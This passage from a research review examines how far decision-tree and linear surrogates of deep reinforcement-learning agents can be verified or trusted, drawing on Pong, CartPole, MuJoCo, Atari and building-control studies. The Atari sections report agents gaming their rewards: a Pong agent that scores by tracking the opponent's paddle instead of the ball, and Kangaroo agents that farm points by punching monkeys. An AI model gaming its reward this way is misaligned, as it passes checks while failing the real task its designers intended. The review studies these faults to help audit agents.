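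Suppose an engineer proves that a CartPole tree never drops the pole from a certain set of starting states, and the teacher starts in one of them. Whenever the teacher chooses the same push as the tree in the same state, both reach the same next state. If they agree at every step, the two episodes are identical and the proof covers both. Disagreements in states the tree never reaches don't affect this result, but a single disagreement in a state it does reach can send the teacher into states outside the proof.

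*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) states that a certificate for a finite-state controller extracted from a neural network also applies to the network if the two give identical outputs for every valid input in the same domain. Such a controller moves between a limited number of internal states. One of the paper's two routes to this guarantee assumes that the network always scores the prescribed action well above the alternatives, so that small errors in its internal state can't change the choice. Establishing this requires analysing the network, which people hope to avoid by using a surrogate.

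If the agreement is only partial, it still limits how far the two policies can differ. Let ε be the share of the teacher's states in which they disagree, and T the number of steps. With the same start and the same chance events, the two episodes stay identical until the first disagreement, so

|teacher's failure probability − surrogate's failure probability| ≤ T × ε

This limit is usually too loose to help. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, decision trees agreed with the neural networks steering a team of drones in 97.9% of held-out states, and episodes lasted up to 200 steps. The limit is then 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, a tree would need to agree with its network in 99.995% of states, even with only one drone.

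The researchers therefore also simulated the original networks. The networks' results on safety properties were within 0.6 percentage points of those calculated from the trees. The calculated collision probability was 0.3%, so the networks would stay below the chosen limit of 1% even if their probability were 0.6 points higher. This is useful evidence about the networks, but it comes from the simulation rather than the proof.

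If a surrogate scores higher than its teacher, at least one of its actions must have a higher Q-value than the teacher's choice in the same state, because the losses of its actions add up to the gap between the two returns. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree, for example, scored 84 points more than its teacher, so its departures from the teacher must add 84 points per episode on average. An auditor could look for the teacher's mistakes by trying both actions in the states where the two disagree, then letting the teacher continue and comparing the returns. But because the two policies differ, a proof that the tree lands safely would not show that the teacher does.

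Equal returns don't guarantee that a surrogate and its agent share other properties either. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* matched its teacher's return but kept swinging the pole from side to side. The paper treats this bounded swing as mathematical proof of stability, but the evidence is 50 successful episodes, which sample only some of the possible starting states.

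The researchers also gave the tree in that paper an extra input, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A plot of the tree's decisions shows that it relies on this sum. This doesn't establish whether the teacher computes anything similar, because the researchers chose the variable themselves.

### The proofs for VIPER's trees

#### Toy Pong

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues could not prove that a decision tree always wins Atari Pong because they had no equations for how the game moves, so they wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball.

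To prove that a tree never loses, however long the game lasts, they showed that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The limit is 40 because the ball travels at most 20 units down and 20 back up, and they assume a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step. Once the ball is back in the upper half, the same argument applies again.

Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, and the tree picks a fixed action in each region of the state space. Bastani and colleagues could therefore describe 40 steps of play exactly with linear inequalities. They added the condition that the ball does not return and gave the result to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such inequalities. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the tree never loses.

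The neural teacher averaged the maximum 250 steps over 50 games, and VIPER's 31-node tree also played perfectly. But Z3 found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The neural teacher did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had others.

Either of two changes fixed the problem. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other made the paddle one unit longer. After each change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

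Neither proof covers the teacher. The first applies to a tree that the researchers edited by hand, and the second to an easier game. Both also assume perfectly elastic bounces, no friction, and a ball that starts in the upper half with a speed in the allowed range.

#### Ten steps of CartPole

For CartPole, Bastani and colleagues checked the three-node tree that keeps the pole up while moving the cart to the right. They wanted to prove that the pole never leans too far if all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. Z3 proved a weaker result in 1.5 seconds, after two simplifications:

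- The proof covers only the first ten steps, while an episode lasts 200.
- It replaces the true motion with a linear approximation, s′ ≈ As + Ba, where A and B are fixed matrices and a is the push.

Ten steps are enough to expose a gross error, such as always pushing in the same direction, which tips the pole past 12 degrees in about that time. A slower fault, such as a swing that grows over 100 steps, would go unnoticed. The linear approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof does not bound the approximation's error, so it strictly applies only to the approximate system and not to CartPole.

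#### Stability

A controller is stable if the system settles at its target from every state in some region around it. Neither the ordinary CartPole tree nor its neural teacher was stable, so Bastani and colleagues replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a standard control method that calculates forces from a model of the physics. The new tree had one test and two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force, and it also earned 200 points.

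The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the controlled system moves. Given such a function E, a system that starts in a region of the form E(s) ≤ ρ stays there and eventually settles at the target. An optimisation program took 3.9 seconds to find ρ = 3.75. The resulting region includes every state in which all four variables are between −0.03 and 0.03.

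The guaranteed range covers only (0.03/0.05)⁴, or about 13%, of the four-variable region of starting states, although the full stable region may cover more. The proof also uses a degree-5 polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, and it applies only to one leaf, the linear formula that controls the cart near the upright position.

This is VIPER's strongest result on CartPole. It shows that when a surrogate will replace its teacher, researchers can choose a teacher for properties that the reward does not measure. The result provides no evidence about deep reinforcement-learning agents, because the teacher was not one.

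#### Robustness in Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, but they could still calculate how far the game's state can change before the tree changes its action. Across five randomly chosen states, this limit ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 when every variable could change at once. The guarantee cannot transfer to the DQN teacher, because the tree receives positions and velocities while the teacher receives images, and a small change to the pixels need not correspond to any change in the ball's position. To compare the tree with a neural network, the researchers had to train a separate network on the tree's seven variables. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

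### Trees that also model value and dynamics

Most surrogates predict only the teacher's next action. Of the 17 decision-tree methods that Saulières lists, two predict Q-values instead. A tree that predicts only actions may show when a lander fires its engine, but not where the lander goes next or whether it usually lands successfully.

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) puts all three kinds of information into one axis-parallel tree. The tree learns from recorded states, actions and rewards, so it needs no access to the network. Each leaf predicts the action, the value (the discounted reward that followed) and the change in each state variable over one step. Each leaf also stores the probability of moving from it to each other leaf.

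To choose a split, the algorithm calculates how much the split would reduce the variation in each of the three quantities. Dividing each reduction G by the variation I in the whole dataset puts them on the same scale:

score = θ₁ G(action)/I(action) + θ₂ G(value)/I(value) + θ₃ G(change)/I(change)

The weights θ determine what the tree describes best. With θ = (1, 0, 0), it is an ordinary surrogate of the policy. Bewley and Lawry first tested the weights on a simple driving task with two state variables. With equal weights and up to 200 leaves, the tree predicted actions and state changes almost as well as trees built for either purpose alone, but it needed more leaves to do so. Its value predictions remained clearly worse than those of a tree built for value alone.

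They then applied the method to LunarLanderContinuous-v2, using 100,000 observations of a SAC agent, the best policy for this task in a public collection. A tree with 450 leaves showed that the agent lands differently from the two sides, although the task is symmetric. When approaching from the left, it flies a straighter route and gets more reward than from the right, where it swings wider and sometimes misses the pad, then has to shuffle along the ground. It also corrects a tilt to one side smoothly but tends to overshoot when correcting a tilt to the other.

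The value and movement figures are direct evidence about the agent because they summarise its own episodes. The evidence for overshooting is weaker because it comes from paths that Bewley and Lawry assembled from the tree's transitions, and the agent may never have flown those paths. One way to check is to give the agent pairs of mirror-image states. A symmetric policy would fire the main engine equally in both states and the side engines in opposite directions.

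Abstract policy graphs, which Topin and Veloso introduced in 2019, describe behaviour over time in a similar way. According to Saulières, each node represents a group of similar states and the action the agent takes in them, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

### A wrong strategy in Pong

A readable policy can be most useful when an agent earns a high return for the wrong reason. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found such a case in Atari Pong. They trained a small neural network on a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from the player's paddle to the ball, then used VIPER to turn it into a decision tree.

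Tracing one of the tree's decisions showed that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. The vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can use the paddle's position in place of the ball's.

Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent continued to play. The object-based agents and separately trained image-based agents both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

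The tree imitated a different network, so it could not show on its own that the image-based agents had the same weakness. It suggested a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by hiding the opponent's paddle. A network may also fail that test because the picture is unfamiliar, so they used a second version of the game in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

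Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this second version on six kinds of image-based agent. The scores are points won minus points lost, as interquartile means:

| Agent | Original Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| Munchausen DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
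| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

People scored higher when they switched to the changed game, so the change does not make it harder for them. Scores collapsed for five of the agents, but IMPALA lost only a few points, and its confidence intervals before and after the change overlap. A strategy found in one agent's surrogate may therefore be absent from another agent that plays the same game.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was hidden. Scores on ordinary Pong alone would not have shown that the two agents used different strategies.

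In Kangaroo, another Atari game, the fault was in the reward. The player is supposed to climb to rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. Anyone who watches an episode can see this without a decision tree. A readable policy was more valuable for the Pong agent because its play looked normal.

The same research group has since changed its approach. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for every low-level action become too complex to read. Their system, NEXUS, uses readable rules only to choose between skills, such as surfacing for oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest, and neural networks to carry them out. They report that NEXUS agents exploit flaws in the reward less than ordinary deep agents do and cope better with simplified games. In the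 fully symbolic version, the rules select the skill directly, so they do not approximate another policy. But they do not explain how the network performs a skill, and a shortcut like the one in Pong could still occur there.

### Evidence for deployment and evidence for an audit

If a surrogate will replace its teacher, the proof has to cover the exact policy that will run, after any pruning, rounding or manual repair. The proof also needs a model of the task with known limits on its error, and should cover all expected starting states and the full length of use. How closely the surrogate matches its teacher does not matter for this purpose. Of VIPER's proofs, the one for toy Pong comes closest to meeting these requirements, because the equations are exact and the argument extends to games of any length. For the CartPole trees, engineers would still need to run long simulations with the true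 equations.

Keeping the teacher in control with a verified tree as a safeguard still leaves a choice between the two. If the system uses the tree's action whenever they disagree, it always acts exactly as the tree would alone.

An audit of the teacher needs evidence from the teacher itself. If a solver finds a state from which the surrogate loses, the auditor can run the teacher from that state and see whether it loses too. If the surrogate suggests that the teacher relies on a certain variable, the auditor can change that variable while keeping the rest of the task as normal as possible, as the Pong researchers did. High surrogate accuracy on held-out teacher episodes makes such suggestions more credible but does not replace these tests.

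Finding no fault in a surrogate is weaker evidence about the agent than finding a fault and confirming it in the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous choice in one state out of 10,000. A small decision tree that omits this choice can still match the agent in 99.99% of states, and it would look safer than the agent.

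## Do results on the classic control tasks hold in harder domains?

The results hold only partly in harder domains. Small surrogates do well on CartPole partly because the task is so easy that many policies with random weights solve it. On simulated robots and Atari games, trees often earn much less reward than the teacher or grow too large to read, although some of these tasks also have surprisingly simple solutions.

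### How easy are the classic tasks?

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured the difficulty of the five classic control tasks without training any policies. They drew the weights of small policies at random from a normal distribution, ran each policy for 20 episodes and recorded its average return. On each task they tested 10,000 policies of each of three types: linear policies, networks with one hidden layer of four units, and networks with two such layers.

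On CartPole-v0, more than 3% of the random linear policies had an average return above 195, so guessing weights at random would solve the task in about 33 attempts on average. The table shows the best return on each task for policies without constant terms, which generally did better than policies with them.

| Task | Solved threshold | Best random linear policy | Best random network, two hidden layers |
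|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot-v1 | −100 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| MountainCar-v0 | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | 90 | 0 | 96.1 |
| Pendulum-v0 | none | −811.6 | −635.3 |

These returns are somewhat inflated, because each belongs to the luckiest of 10,000 policies over only 20 episodes. On Acrobot this hardly matters, since even the tenth-best linear policy scored about −80. (Oller and colleagues use a stricter Acrobot threshold of −60, which no guess reached.)

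None of Oller and colleagues' random guesses reached −110 on the discrete version of MountainCar, although they count it among the tasks that simple networks or even linear policies can solve. A linear solution does exist, since Engelhardt and colleagues' one-node oblique tree averaged −104.1. Random guessing probably missed it because of the scale of the inputs. The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, while its position starts near −0.5, so a policy reacts mainly to velocity only if it gives velocity a far larger weight than position. The velocity weight in Engelhardt and colleagues' tree is about 112 times the position weight, and fewer than 1% of random pairs of weights differ that much. Random guessing therefore measures how common good weights are, and a task can have a simple good policy even when such weights are rare.

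Pendulum is the hardest of the five by this test. The best of 30,000 guesses scored −635, while researchers have set thresholds for it from −400 to −140. This fits the surrogate results, in which Pendulum needed an oblique tree of depth 5. Surrogates tend to lose the most reward on Pendulum and LunarLander, but Oller and colleagues did not test LunarLander.

### What does a small surrogate's success show?

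If random policies also solve a task, a surrogate's success shows that a simple solution exists, but it is weak evidence that the extraction method works well or that the teacher was needed.

For example, ITER tests 110 oblique trees and keeps the one with the highest return. On CartPole, a random linear policy is the same thing as a random oblique tree of depth 1. If 3% of such trees solve the task, the chance that at least one of 110 random trees does so is

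1 − 0.97¹¹⁰ ≈ 96%

A search with no teacher would therefore almost always succeed on CartPole-v0. Engelhardt and colleagues used CartPole-v1, where the pole has to stay up for longer, so guesses probably succeed less often there. Still, without a comparison with random trees, their depth-1 result on CartPole is weak evidence for ITER. Their results on Pendulum, where guessing fails, are much better evidence.

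Small tasks are also useful because they run quickly and are easy to inspect. Oller and colleagues tested 10,000 linear CartPole policies in just over three minutes on one 32-core machine. Kohler and colleagues could produce far more surrogates for the simpler tasks than for Atari, so their results on the simpler tasks show much better how outcomes vary from run to run. MountainCar has two named variables, so a reader can notice when a printed program pushes the car the wrong way, as happened with the PIRL programs.

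Some small tasks also have a known best return, so researchers can measure exactly how much return a simple policy loses. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out that nobody knows the highest possible return on the popular robot tasks. They recommend the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, as a baseline because its optimal policy can be calculated.

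Compared with CartPole, harder tasks may have more state variables, several continuous actions, or inputs without a clear meaning, and they may require the agent to remember earlier observations. Most studies change several of these properties at once, which makes it hard to tell why a surrogate fails.

### Robots with several continuous actions

In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the agent sets the torque at every joint of a simulated robot and earns reward mainly for moving forward. HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Walker2d (a two-legged walker) each have 17 state variables and six torques. Swimmer has eight state variables and two torques.

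In 2018, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for HalfCheetah from a PPO teacher. The tree earned 4,014 points, 96% of the teacher's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes (4,878 tests and 4,879 leaves). If each test holds two numbers and each leaf holds six torques, the tree contains about 39,000 numbers. A PPO policy network of the default size has about 5,700 weights and biases on this task. The tree was too large for a person to read, though it may have been easier than the network for software to analyse.

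In 2026, Ringer and Tokic tested trees limited to 1,024 leaves, with mixed results. The table compares these trees, before pruning, with the best linear policies that Mania and colleagues found by optimising reward directly. Ringer and Tokic used version 3 of each task, while Mania and colleagues used version 1, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Best linear policy |
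|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 (SAC) | 5,023 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 (SAC) | 1,815 | 11,389 |
| Swimmer | 355 (TD3) | 355 | 365 |

The tree matched its teacher on Swimmer but earned 44% less return than the teacher on HalfCheetah and 54% less on Walker2d. On Walker2d, as on Hopper, a robot earns about 1,000 points just for staying upright, so the tree reproduced even less of the teacher's walking than its return suggests. The standard deviation of its return was 1,061 points, compared with 401 for the teacher, probably because the tree fell early in some episodes.

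Ringer and Tokic nevertheless count Walker2d as solved, using their own threshold of 1,500. Kohler and colleagues lowered the threshold for Hopper from 3,800 to 2,000 because a ready-made teacher scored only 2,200. "Solved" is therefore as loosely defined on these harder tasks as on the classic ones.

The two HalfCheetah trees also show how much depends on the teacher. VIPER's tree kept a far larger share of its teacher's return, but Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree earned about 1,000 points more because it imitated a much faster runner. (Bastani and colleagues do not state which version of HalfCheetah they used.)

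#### Why trees need so many leaves

Ringer and Tokic think their trees lost reward because of the limit on leaves. Continuous actions make this limit more severe, because each leaf in an ordinary tree holds one fixed action, so the tree has to approximate a smoothly changing force with a limited set of fixed values.

Suppose the correct force rises steadily from −1 to 1 with one state variable, and the tree's error must be at most 0.1. Each leaf can cover a range of 0.2, so the tree needs 10 leaves. If the force is instead the sum of two variables, each contributing half the range, an axis-parallel tree needs 10 × 10 = 100 leaves, and with n variables it needs 10ⁿ. A linear policy needs only n weights. Real trees can need far fewer leaves because robots visit only a small part of their state space, but the comparison explains why a tree can be larger than a linear policy.

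The problem is worse when the agent must choose several actions at once. A split that helps predict the torque at the knee may be useless for the hip, but a single tree has to predict both torques. One remedy is to put a linear formula in each leaf, as in ORCAID's trees. This reduces the number of leaves but makes each leaf harder to read.

#### Linear policies for robots

Mania and colleagues trained their linear policies without a teacher or a neural network. Their method, Augmented Random Search, works as follows:

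1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Pick several random changes to the weights. For each change, run one episode with it added and one with it subtracted.
3. Keep the changes whose better episode earned the most.
4. Adjust the weights along each remaining change, in proportion to the difference between its two returns, and repeat from step 2.

The method also rescales each state variable by its average and standard deviation. This avoids the problem that MountainCar's small velocities probably caused for random guessing.

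The best linear policy for Walker2d scored almost three times as high as Ringer and Tokic's neural teacher. For Humanoid, a simulated human body, the best linear policy scored 11,600, the highest return in the literature at the time. A Humanoid that stands still scores about 5,000, so this policy did more than stay upright.

These are the best results over all settings and three random seeds. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 seeds, about 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% succeeded on Walker2d. Linear policies also do not match networks on every task. On HalfCheetah, SAC reached about 11,500 points after 10 million steps, while the linear policies averaged 5,024.

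The tree's return on Walker2d is low, but a good simple policy exists for the task. It belongs to a different family of policies and is hard to find.

Good linear policies may be harder to find by imitation than by direct optimisation. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) used a similar random search to train linear policies to imitate an expert. The policies did well on several locomotion tasks, but not on Ant-v2 or Humanoid-v2 within a reasonable training time. Mania and colleagues found good linear policies for earlier versions of both tasks, so the failure is probably due to the training method rather than the use of linear policies.

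A linear policy can also be simple in form but hard to read. On HalfCheetah it has 17 × 6 = 102 weights, and a reader has to use all of them to work out the torques for a single time step. On Humanoid, with 376 state variables and 17 torques, it has 6,392 weights. The success of linear policies on these tasks therefore shows that a high return often does not require a network, but it does not show that a person could follow the linear policies.

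### Atari games with many state variables

Atari games have a small set of discrete actions, so surrogates don't have to output continuous torques. The games are hard because of their inputs, even when surrogates receive Kohler and colleagues' object lists instead of images.

With these inputs, trees did better than the other surrogates. A fairly small tree solved Pong, which has 20 state variables in this form. No surrogate reached the threshold of 2,000 points on Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables.

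The small neural networks also failed on Seaquest, so the result does not show that trees in particular fail in large state spaces. Kohler and colleagues limited the number of samples and the size of every surrogate, so a larger tree or more data might have worked. The object lists may also omit information that was available to the teacher in the image.

The researchers then asked which properties of a task predict how simple its surrogates are. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each surrogate's inference time or size from seven attributes of the task and teacher. The importance scores below add up to about 100 for each measure.

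| Attribute | Importance for inference time | Importance for size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of state variables | 80.87 | 35.52 |
| Length of the teacher's episodes | 11.39 | 9.28 |
| Return of a random policy | 2.26 | 4.75 |
| Teacher's return | 1.51 | 16.80 |
| Solved threshold | 1.41 | 14.26 |
| Number of actions | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Teacher's return minus the threshold | 1.15 | 17.37 |

The number of state variables was the best predictor of both measures. This is partly because a linear policy or a network needs more weights when it has more inputs, whether or not the task is harder. The study covered only 16 tasks, and the three with more than 100 state variables were all Atari games, so the forest could hardly separate the effect of many variables from other features of Atari.

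The low score for the number of actions is similarly weak evidence that actions don't matter. The score relates to how long a surrogate takes to run, not how much reward it loses, and the number of actions doesn't distinguish six continuous torques from six buttons.

A policy with many inputs does not always need to be complicated. A linear policy can control Humanoid, which has 376 input variables, and playing Pong depends mostly on the ball and the paddles. A game like Seaquest is harder because many objects can matter at different moments.

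### Inputs without names

Most Atari agents receive images, and a tree that tests single pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Qian and colleagues addressed this in ReShap by placing a neural network in front of the surrogate. The network reduces four consecutive frames of 84 × 84 pixels (28,224 values) to 16 numbers, which the surrogate uses to choose an action.

The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's. For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues say only that the trees matched their teachers almost exactly.

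| Game and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |

Linear regression fails on RoadRunner for the same reason as on LunarLander, since the order of the 18 actions has no meaning.

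The results for the trees look excellent, but the percentages don't show how well the teachers played. At least some played very poorly. The A2C teachers for RoadRunner and Ms. Pac-Man each pressed the same button in every recorded state, and Qian and colleagues correctly set these cases aside as uninformative. If the PPO and DQN teachers were also weak, they would be easy to match, but readers can't check how well they played without raw returns.

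A more basic problem is that the tree explains decisions using features that have no clear meaning. In one example, the PPO tree for Ms. Pac-Man chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. As in the user study, nobody can tell whether these tests concern a ghost, a pellet or a wall. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain this decision in plain language, but its explanation only restated that one feature was above its threshold and two were below theirs.

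The surrogate also can't run without the network that computes its inputs. That network has about 128,000 weights if its layers are the standard sizes. The tree replaces only the last part of the agent, so the part that processes the image stays opaque. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and plan to use models that process both images and text to find features with clearer meanings.

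#### Named objects

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, had earlier used inputs that people can recognise. Their program converts each frame into a list of sprites, the small figures that make up the picture:

1. Treat the most common colour in the frame as the background.
2. Group neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a sprite.
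3. Record the position of each sprite, and calculate its velocity from the change since the previous frame.

They then trained a decision tree on these values to imitate Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in 13 Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and the top three levels of the tree concern the paddle's position and movement. For example, if the paddle is already moving left, the tree tends to keep moving it left. Readers can compare such a rule with what they see on the screen.

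The features are also flawed. When the ball touches the paddle in Breakout, the program merges them into a new sprite because they have the same colour. In Boxing, the boxers' moving arms create many different shapes, and the tree was less accurate there than in most other games.

Sieusahai and Guzdial tested the trees on new episodes, in which the agent waited longer before its first move. They also ran a version with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action with a probability of 25% instead of carrying out the agent's choice. These are some of the surrogate accuracies:

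| Game | Ordinary game | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% |

The figures for sticky actions are probably the better guide. Without sticky actions, the games contain little randomness, so episodes with different waiting times may soon become nearly identical. In Space Invaders, the tree was more accurate on the new episodes than in cross-validation on the old ones (78.9%). As with the laps in CarRacing, the new episodes may have included near-copies of the training data.

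Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested whether the agent relied on the same sprites as the surrogate. They used an ensemble of 100 trees to find changes to the most important sprites that would alter the surrogate's prediction, then showed the changed states to the agent. The agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average, with a range of 41% to 95% across games. Unlike accuracy alone, this is direct evidence about the agent. But they report no comparison with changes to unimportant sprites, which might also have altered many of the agent's actions.

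They do not report the trees' episode reward, so it is unclear how well their Ms. Pac-Man tree plays, although it has recognisable inputs and high accuracy. ReShap's tree for the same game has a high relative score, but its inputs are unnamed. Neither study shows that a readable tree with recognisable inputs can play Ms. Pac-Man well.

### Memory

The classic control tasks give the agent everything it needs at each step, including velocities, so a surrogate can choose actions from the current observation alone. In many other tasks, a single observation is not enough. For example, one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

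Researchers usually solve this by adding the recent past to the inputs. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the ball's velocity and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Sieusahai and Guzdial used sprite velocities and, in games with sticky actions, the agent's last action. ReShap uses four frames.

This works for short memories, but it can make a surrogate harder to read. Suppose a CartPole agent received only positions and angles. The one-node tree of Engelhardt and colleagues uses the term 19.15θ + 1.52ω, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. The simulator advances by 0.02 seconds per step, so ω is roughly 50 times the change in angle since the last step. The term then becomes

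95.2 × current angle − 76.0 × previous angle

The surrogate's action is about the same, but the formula no longer shows that it responds to a falling pole.

This approach soon becomes impractical for longer memories. An agent that must remember a key it saw 500 steps earlier would need 500 sets of inputs, or a designer who knew in advance that the key mattered. A surrogate with its own internal states, such as the finite-state controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, could store the memory directly. None of the tree experiments described here tests a task with such a long delay, so they don't show how much reward trees would lose.

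### Several agents

When several agents share a task, a surrogate's success also depends on what the other agents do. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to this setting with two methods. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains one tree at a time while neural teachers control the other agents. The second, also called MAVIPER, trains all of a team's trees together.

MAVIPER changes the weights that VIPER gives to states. For agent i, the weight of a state s is

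wᵢ(s) = average of [Qᵢ(s, teacher's action, b) − min Qᵢ(s, a, b)]

The average runs over the other agents' possible actions b, and the minimum over agent i's own actions a. A state therefore gets a high weight if agent i's choice matters whatever the others do. MAVIPER also grows all the trees one level at a time and predicts what each finished tree will do. It drops training examples in which too few trees would act correctly, because one agent's correct move is often useless if its teammates fail.

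Milani and colleagues tested both methods on three simple games in which agents move around a two-dimensional space for 25 steps. They limited the trees to a depth of 6. When a tree replaced only one agent and the rest kept their neural networks, MAVIPER's trees achieved at least 75% of the teacher's performance in all three games. IVIPER did almost as well.

The methods differed more when trees controlled a whole team. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which one is real. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes and IVIPER's in 33%. Judging from the trees, this is probably because MAVIPER's defenders usually each focused on a different target, while both of IVIPER's focused on the real one, which left the other uncovered and helped the opponent guess.

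Surrogates that work well individually can therefore fail as a team. The games are short and involve at most four agents, so the study does not show how well the method works in longer games or with more agents. In the predator–prey game, the inputs also reduce most relative positions to their signs, such as left or right, which suits trees that test one variable at a time.

### Heating and energy in buildings

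Building control is a promising application because its inputs, such as temperatures and prices, have clear meanings, and operators already use simple rules. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a method for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. A reinforcement-learning controller with a model of the building makes decisions for many sampled situations, and the method turns its partly random choices into one fixed action per situation. CART then fits an axis-parallel tree to these decisions. Another algorithm checks the tree's decision paths and corrects the nodes that fail.

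Covering every combination of inputs would be impossible, so the researchers sample situations according to how likely they are to occur. This saves effort, but it may leave the tree with few examples of rare events, such as an extreme heatwave.

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) compares a tree with its teacher, an agent that decides when to charge and discharge a battery, and with the control strategy already in use. The tree did better than the existing strategy but worse than the agent. Its rules match common sense, in that it discharges the battery when there is enough charge and the economic conditions are favourable.

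One likely reason for the loss is that the agent also uses forecasts of demand and prices, which the simplified tree ignores. The tree can therefore explain a decision to discharge at a high price, but not a decision to wait for an even higher price expected in the evening. A larger tree could include the forecasts, though each hour of forecast would add variables.

The researchers suggest replacing the existing strategy with the tree if the building's operator wants a simple, transparent system. This is a sensible use of a surrogate that loses reward, because a readable tree that does better than the current rules is an improvement for the operator, even if a neural network would save more.
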